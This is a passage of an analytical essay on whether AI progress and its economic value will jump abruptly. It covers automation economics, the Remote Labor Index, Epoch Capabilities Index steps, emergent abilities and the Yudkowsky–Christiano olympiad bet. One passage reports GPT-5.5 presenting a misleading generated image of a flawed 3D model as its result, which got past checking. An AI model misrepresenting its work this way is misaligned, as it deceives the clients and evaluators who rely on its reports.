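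AI Impacts' condition for reconsidering is therefore too strict. It requires evidence that the human range is narrow, but the human-competition argument requires only that AI cross the range quickly, which can also happen if progress is fast. *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* similarly claims that the breadth of the human range determines how long we will have between AI that matters economically and AI that is dangerous, but that time depends just as much on the pace of AI progress.

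Alexander recognized that a wide human range might not be reassuring. If people are as far beyond other animals as his invented scale implies, human evolution is stronger evidence that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. He admitted that AI progress up to 2017 hadn't followed that pattern.

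If AI crosses the human range quickly, it can overtake many people in a short time without any jump in its ability. Suppose human ability follows a bell curve and the human range spans six standard deviations, which includes nearly everyone. If AI crosses that range steadily over 49 years, it overtakes about 5% of people in the year when it overtakes the most. If it takes five years, that figure is about 45%. With a new model every six months during those five years, no single release would overtake more than about 24% of people, and each would improve on the last by the same amount. This would be a drastic change for the people overtaken, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity in ability.

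In contests that resemble a long match, the pace of improvement determines how much time the losing side has to react. A program that gains 43 points a year takes about 28 months to go from 50 points below the champion to 50 above, while one that gains 430 points a year takes 12 weeks.

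## The rise in value when AI can replace a whole worker

Most jobs need several skills, and AI improves at them unevenly. In its "uneven skills" argument, AI Impacts reasons that a machine can take over a job only when it is good enough at every part of it, and by the time its weakest skill reaches that level, its other skills may be far above human level. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump as they became common. Similar jumps could occur in many areas once AI can do whole jobs.

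In a made-up example, a job needs five skills, and AI reaches human level at one more of them every two years. Its ability at each skill also doubles every two years. When AI reaches human level at the fifth skill, it is already 16, 8, 4 and 2 times as good as a person at the first four.

AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can replace a whole worker. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. The group also points out that one kind of process often replaces another, so large jumps would be more common if such replacements caused them. It concedes that a machine can't lend all its strengths to a person. If a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human driver's steering.

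AI Impacts concludes that the argument "seems successfully countered", with two possible exceptions. AI Impacts may have missed a trend of such jumps elsewhere, perhaps because they are hard to measure or look like the first appearance of something. There may also be another reason to expect a jump from AGI, especially if tools that assist people don't do much to soften it.

Speed could be such a reason. Language models write much faster than people can read, so an AI that needs a person's help at every step works at roughly that person's pace. It can work at full speed only when nobody has to help.

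### A job that is nearly automated

Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of a job and does it instantly and at no cost, while a person does the rest as before. The job then takes 1 − *s* of the original time, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*). The table compares this with two slower cases. In one, AI works 100 times as fast as a person. In the other, AI works instantly, but a person has to check its work, which takes a tenth of the time those tasks used to take.

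| Share of the job automated | AI works instantly | AI works 100 times as fast | AI works instantly, but a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 100 | 10 |

If AI works instantly and needs no checking, automating the last few tasks speeds up a job the most. Going from 50% to 51% automation makes the job 2% faster, while going from 98% to 99% makes it twice as fast. But if the AI is 100 times as fast as a person, automating the final 1% only doubles the job's speed, and if people check the AI's work, it makes the job just 9% faster. A big jump at the end therefore requires an AI that can do every task and that people trust enough to stop checking its work.

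Full automation also removes the limit that staff size puts on total output. An office of 50 people that automates 99% of its work can do at most the work of 5,000, while one that automates all of it can do as much as its computers can handle.

Whether the gain is sudden also depends on how AI takes over the last human tasks. If AI takes over another tenth of the job every year, the speed-up is limited to 2x after five years and 10x after nine, and has no limit after ten. If the human share instead halves every year, the limit doubles every year and there is no jump. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy that learns to automate tasks from data. It finds that even if the economy eventually automates every task, the human share falls slowly in the long run, as a power of time. If the share were 1/*t* after *t* years, for example, it would take ten years to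 fall to 10% and a hundred to fall to 1%. The model still allows explosive growth if the economy keeps accumulating capital.

### Replacing a worker all at once

In many jobs, doing one part badly spoils the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists describe such work with "O-ring" models, introduced in a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. These models multiply together the quality of every task to get the quality of the result.

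In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. They find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly.

In a simple example, a worker has 40 hours a week for five tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 10 percentage points to its quality, up to 100%. The result is worth $1,000 a week multiplied by the quality of each task, and the wage is $300. Without machines, the worker spends eight hours on each task and does each at 80%, so the result is worth 0.8⁵ × $1,000, or $328. If a free machine does one task at 70%, the worker has ten hours for each of the other four and does them perfectly. The result is then worth $700, even though the machine does its task less well than the worker did.

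A second machine wouldn't help, because the worker already does the remaining tasks perfectly. The firm's only other good option is to automate all five tasks and save the wage:

| Quality of the machines | Weekly profit with the worker and one machine | Weekly profit with five machines |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $400 | $168 |
| 80% | $500 | $328 |
| 90% | $600 | $590 |
| 95% | $650 | $774 |
| 99% | $690 | $951 |

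The firm keeps the worker until the machines reach a little over 90%, and then automates the other four tasks at once. Its profit doesn't jump when it switches, because the two options are equally profitable at that point, as with the fast gun in the payoff-threshold argument. But after the switch, further improvements in the machines raise profit more than three times as fast as before.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a more general version of this result. If automation is continuous, firms switch a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

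The abrupt switch in the example also depends on the firm having only one worker. A firm with a hundred people in the same job can employ fewer of them as soon as AI does part of the work, so its savings begin long before AI can replace any one of them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, likewise finds that smooth technical change usually moves tasks between jobs smoothly. The exceptions are changes in the number of separate jobs and the arrival of standard ways to hand over work, which can reorganize jobs abruptly.

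### The drop-in remote worker

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the value of AI's work could rise rather suddenly with the arrival of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company as a new employee does. Such an AI would avoid much of the work of fitting today's models into a business. If it arrives before companies have finished putting weaker models to use, they might skip that stage and adopt it directly.

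The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in 2025 but was less confident that such an AI would arrive soon. He thought the main obstacle was that models don't learn on the job. A new employee may not be much use at first but becomes valuable by learning the firm's preferences and correcting mistakes, whereas a model mostly starts over each time. Patel expected a large discontinuity in the value of AI once developers solved this problem. He added that copies of one model could pool what they learned in many different jobs, which no group of people can do.

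Better AI could also reduce how often people have to step in. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat a job as a series of steps and let AI carry out neighbouring steps as an unbroken "chain". Suppose a person checks the work at the end of every chain. If AI can do every step of a ten-step job except the fifth, the person has to check two chains and do one step by hand. Once AI can do the fifth step too, the person only has to check the work once, at the end. The paper's model implies that productivity rises non-linearly as AI improves, though such a rise can still be gradual.

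Aschenbrenner and Patel both identify a specific ability that AI lacks, which AI Impacts did not do in its original argument. Their case is weaker if developers can add that ability a little at a time. An AI that remembers a firm's preferences for a week is more useful than an AI that forgets them overnight, though less useful than an experienced employee. Firms that have already reorganized around weaker AI would also gain less from a drop-in worker, because they would already be using more of what AI can do.

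### Bottlenecks in the wider economy

Even if AI replaced every remote worker, the economy would still depend on other kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they hold back output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

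Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at that value infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. They estimate that work people could do remotely makes up about a third of the economy, and calculate that automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by only 18%.

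The gains are small partly because a task's share of spending falls when the task becomes very cheap. People buy more of it, but not enough to offset the lower price. A modern chip has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet payments for computers fell from about 4.3% of American business income around 2000 to 3.0% recently.

The 18% also leaves out the work that the replaced people could do instead. If everything the economy had been spending on remote work could move to other tasks without loss, output would grow by a further factor of 1.5, for a total gain of nearly 80%. The true gain would probably be between these two figures, since an accountant can't immediately become an electrician and might need tools that don't exist yet. Neither figure includes the effects of AI that speeds up research or designs robots to do the remaining work.

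Jones and Tonetti include research in their simulations of future growth. In one, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite around 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them.

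The simulations rest on uncertain data. To measure how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, this minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Critics also doubt that the past is a good guide. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because the blogger expects automation sooner than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Someone who expects AI to do nearly everything soon, including physical work, has little reason to accept a calculation that leaves two thirds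 of the economy unchanged.

Bottlenecks don't limit harm in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that damage to a single link can do great harm to the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman at software but couldn't replace most workers might add little to output, but somebody could use it to hack the financial system.

### From a fifth of jobs to all of them

Davidson forecasts that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years. That is much faster than Jones and Tonetti's forecast, but it doesn't involve a jump. As Alexander explains in his review on Astral Codex Ten, being able to do a job here only means being clever enough for it. Firms might still have to adapt the AI to particular tasks, and it would need a robot body to do plumbing.

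Davidson uses effective computing power, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. He estimates that AI that can do every job needs between ten and a billion times as much of it as AI that can do a fifth of jobs, and most likely 10,000 times as much. He bases this on rough comparisons. For example, GPT-4 had about 100 times as much effective computing power as GPT-3, and the difference in what they could do seemed smaller than the difference between doing a fifth of jobs and doing all of them. Closing a 10,000-fold gap in three years would require effective computing power to grow about 22-fold a year. In Davidson's model, it grows very fast because investors spend more and AI takes over much of AI research.

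Davidson also assumes weaker bottlenecks than Jones and Tonetti. His central value for substitution corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, changing σ to this value alone would raise the gain from automating all remote work from 18% to 125%. They cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which should be at least as large as σ. Davidson's value is near the top of that range, though he uses it mainly for research and they use theirs for the whole economy.

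If the share of jobs that AI can do rose evenly over the three years, it would go from 20% to 47%, 73% and then 100%. With people doing the rest, the maximum speed-up would rise from 1.25 times to 1.9 and then 3.75, and at 100% this limit would disappear. People would have some warning, but most of the increase would come in the last year. Since Davidson mostly assumes continuous progress, his forecast isn't independent evidence against a jump.

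### Whole projects and finished products

The best direct evidence on whether AI can do whole pieces of work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI systems on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Most are past client jobs bought from the freelancers who did them. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI systems get the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI passed on 2.5% of projects.

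About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%. The best score published before then was 4.2%, by Opus 4.6. Some of the increase came from a better set-up. The Center gave the newest models more professional software and had a second AI criticize their drafts. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the others.

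AI's pass rate on whole projects can climb steeply even if it improves steadily at each part. Suppose each project has ten parts, all of them have to be good enough, and AI is equally likely to succeed at each. A pass rate of 2.5% then means that AI succeeds at about 69% of the parts, and a pass rate of 15.8% means about 83%. If it succeeded at 95% of the parts, it would pass 60% of projects, and at 99% it would pass 90%. Real projects aren't this uniform, so these figures are only illustrative.

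The results also support AI Impacts' premise that AI's skills are uneven. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

Human checking also remains necessary. The Center built an AI judge that agreed with people about the average score of earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make a convincing picture that supposedly showed it, so a judge had to open the model to see its flaws.

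A high score on the index still wouldn't mean that AI could replace whole workers, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with other people, physical work or a long wait for results. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the same point about three such tests, because their tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work, using 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (October 2026) that the models couldn't yet automate the organization's work. The newer models that Epoch AI tested in November also fell short, including the two that led its general index of ability, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

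AI could earn a lot of money before it can replace most workers. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come mainly from a few fields where very capable AI is especially profitable, such as chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12% on their test of work in these fields.

Progress on separate tasks looks gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little evidence of abrupt jumps within narrow groups of tasks, and concluded that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks at once. This makes a sudden leap in skills less likely, but it doesn't rule out a jump in value when AI can do the last remaining task in a job.

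Even a large gain at one kind of task may raise total output only modestly. For instance, if coding takes half the time needed to make software and AI makes it three times as fast, developers can finish only 50% more software unless design, testing and review speed up too.

Partial automation can also increase the demand for human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours. This fits Gans and Goldfarb's finding that workers can earn more when AI makes their remaining tasks more valuable. But it may instead be that clients are more likely to use AI in large projects.

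The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. These cuts don't show that AI has replaced whole workers, because a company can also cut jobs when AI does only a fifth of each employee's work.

### How to recognize a jump in value

The clearest evidence for a jump would come from firms that already use the best AI heavily. Suppose a new model improved by the usual amount on separate tasks, but within a few months these firms were getting several times as much useful work from AI because people no longer had to do or check the remaining steps. If this happened in many occupations at once, it would be the further reason AI Impacts asked for. Firms that had hardly used AI before would provide weaker evidence, because they might only be catching up.

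The argument would look wrong if the human work needed per finished product kept falling at a steady rate, even below 10% and then 1%, while people moved to the remaining tasks. It would also look weaker if the last human tasks disappeared at very different times in different jobs. Patel's discontinuity would look less likely if partial improvements in AI's memory brought steady gains in value.

Output per hour of human work is a poor measure for this purpose because it becomes infinite when the last human hour disappears, even if that hour contributed little. The total cost of a finished product, including computers and checking, is a better measure. National growth figures may not help in time either. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations based on past American business, for the next 75 years, economies that will eventually automate every task grow almost exactly like those that never will.

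## Jumps in AI performance so far

One argument in the catalogue is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AI Impacts had heard people claim that AlphaZero was a jump, at least in the ability to play several games with the same system. If it was, similar technologies might be unusually likely to produce more jumps.

AI Impacts hadn't investigated the claim. It didn't know whether anybody had been trying to build one system for many games, and a sudden gain means less if nobody had. It also thought that one jump, among all the areas where AI was progressing, wouldn't make others much more likely or show where to expect them.

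The group would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure people had already been working on. It might raise its expectations by more than the new base rate alone would justify. Such a jump would also suggest that the many people who expect jumps are right, even if nobody has found a good explicit argument for their view.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a jump, while Christiano attributes it to people having neglected the field earlier. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano would expect far fewer jumps like AlphaGo if funding reached trillions of dollars. Spending has since grown enormously, so AI progress from 2024 to 2026 also tests his view.

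### Steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Developers have worked hard on these tests, so the index meets the second half of AI Impacts' condition. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI later put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and 6 a year for non-reasoning models.

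The two largest steps since GPT-4 came from the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0 points in December. No later step in Epoch AI's data, which run to August 2026, exceeds 3.2 points.

These steps can be sized by AI Impacts' method. At 8 points a year, o1-mini's gain equals ten months of progress. Just under three months had passed since the previous record, so the jump was worth about seven months. The table gives the results for other rates too:

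| Model | Gain in points | Months since previous record | Jump at 6 points a year | Jump at 8 points a year | Jump at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 6.6 | 2.8 | 11 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| o1 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 9 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Both together | 12.7 | 5.9 | 19 months | 13 months | 4 months |

The lower rates are fairer because the rate of 15 points a year includes these two steps. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1-mini is 133 to 138, so o1-mini's lead over the previous record could have been from 3 to 8 points. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the index.

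GPT-4 may have been a jump of similar size. It scored 126 in March 2023, 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released that June. If the original GPT-3.5, from March 2022, was about as good as that later version, GPT-4 brought 20 months of progress in a year, a jump of eight months. The record then hardly moved for a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. However, Epoch AI warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are highly uncertain.

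Progress has mostly come in much smaller steps since then. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the typical leader held it for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the index rises about two points in seven weeks.

Epoch AI also tested statistically for a break in the trend. In three of its four measures, reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the index, its two trend lines are 4.7 points apart when reasoning models first appeared, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no break. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained them for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year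 of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers during training, so AI may not have jumped as much at other work.

A larger step may have happened since August. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, put the best score at 174 in late 2026, when the trend pointed to about 168. But it also gave GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126, so the scale had probably changed. Even if the extra six points are real, they equal only about five months of progress at the trend's pace.

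### Whether ten years is a sensible threshold

At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump on the index would be a gain of 150 points. The best score rose by 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Even the weakest model in Epoch AI's data, a small chatbot from April 2023, scores only 108 points below Fable 5.

The threshold looks even stranger when applied to METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled about every four months. Ten years of progress at that rate is 30 doublings, so a ten-year jump from 16 hours would produce an AI that could complete tasks taking a person about two million years.

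The absence of ten-year jumps in recent AI is therefore weak evidence that AI won't change abruptly. Suppose human-level AI is 30 points above today's best model. If developers got there in a single step, it would be a jump of only two years' progress, though most people would surely call it abrupt. The ten-year threshold makes more sense for ships and bridges, which improved slowly enough that a single step could plausibly equal ten years of progress.

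Another way to identify a jump is to check whether a new model scores outside the range expected from earlier models. Epoch AI calculates a 90% range for the next record-setting model on each trend. For non-reasoning models, the top of that range was about 138 in September 2024 and 139 in December. Of the first reasoning models, o1-mini scored 136.6, just inside the range, and o1 scored 142.7, clearly above it. By this standard, reasoning models broke the trend, though the jump was small when measured in years of progress.

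AI Impacts asked for a "substantial" jump without saying how large it had to be. If it meant a jump equal to ten years of progress, the size it uses for its base rate, nothing on the index is close to large enough. If about one year is enough, reasoning models probably qualify, and they would be a reason to expect more jumps of that size. That is a much weaker claim than saying AI will go from modest to overwhelming in one step, though a year of progress amounts to more now than it did in 2023.

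### New tests and tests that run out

Some individual tests show much larger gains. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at the time was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up.

These gains are impressive, but the test was too new to have a trend to compare them with. Its designers deliberately chose puzzles that were hard for AI, so a low starting score was to be expected. The apparent size of each gain also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the rise to July and the rise from July to September are about equal. But the ratio of the score to its distance from 100% grew 86-fold by July and only about fourfold from July to September.

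Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the index, slightly less than Fable 5 had six weeks earlier, which suggests that its general abilities hadn't jumped. Scores also depend on the software used with the model. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Comparing the 99.9% with the 0.50% from March would therefore confuse a change in software with a change in the model.

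The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests are better evidence because they have a longer record. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the Institute reported results above the earlier trend. A few such results could reflect either a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. For example, if a score had been rising by 10 points a year, it could jump by 5 points and then continue at its old rate, or its rate could double. After six months, the score would be 5 points above the old trend in both cases. After two years, it would still be 5 points above the trend if it had jumped, but 20 points above if its rate had doubled.

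In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model that could do a week's work might get much the same result as one that could do a year's, so these tasks could now miss a very large jump. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often reach their limit within two years. They recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities instead of only extending old trends.

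### Emergent abilities

Researchers have also disagreed about whether language models suddenly gain abilities as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no simple arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

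Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the suddenness. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95%, 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

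This explains why many of the graphs look sudden, but the all-or-nothing score still matters, because a bank balance with one wrong digit is still wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano's readers had a similar argument about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could tell from that trend at what point a model would go from a toy to something useful, which is also Yudkowsky's objection to relying on smooth trends. Christiano replied that he was happy to make gradualist forecasts about jobs, revenue or any existing test, and that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he didn't like those.

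Sudden jumps can also come from chance differences between training runs. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models of each size that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, each model either learned the skill well or hardly learned it at all, and larger models succeeded more often. The chance of success changed smoothly with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a leap. Companies can afford to train very few of their largest models, so such a leap could surprise them.

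Progress on practical work looks smoother, as in Mertens and colleagues' study of text-based tasks. The original examples of emergence also don't meet AI Impacts' condition very well. They compare models of different sizes rather than successive records over time, and few people had been trying to make language models good at sums that a calculator could already do.

### The mathematics olympiad

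Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question on which their numerical forecasts differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems but not the last and hardest, scoring just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question then resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

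Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low and there was almost no trend to extend.

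The forecasts also depended on how hard olympiad problems are. An unsigned comment, apparently by Christiano, is copied on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Its writer had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised the estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. This means that AI improved faster than he thought likely, not that it improved in a jump.

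Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals were only a small advance on what AI could already do. A coach of the American team rated the five solved problems at 25 or below on his difficulty scale and the sixth at 50. Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved an American olympiad problem rated 30. The new models were more reliable, since each had only one chance to submit its answers. But the problems were too easy or too hard to show much else.

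A medal is also a pass-or-fail measure. Five complete solutions earn 35 points, which was exactly the cutoff for gold that year, so a model that solved one fewer problem would have missed it.

Another post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, claims that METR's trend had pointed to such a result. It starts with a model that could reliably do 20-minute tasks and doubles that length three times to get 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes contestants have for each problem. But its writer made this calculation after the contest, and a reader replied that the phrase "was predictable" made them suspect the writer of adjusting the assumptions to fit the result.

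Christiano would have preferred to make more bets. He thought many other questions were more relevant to whether progress is continuous, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find one on which their forecasts differed.
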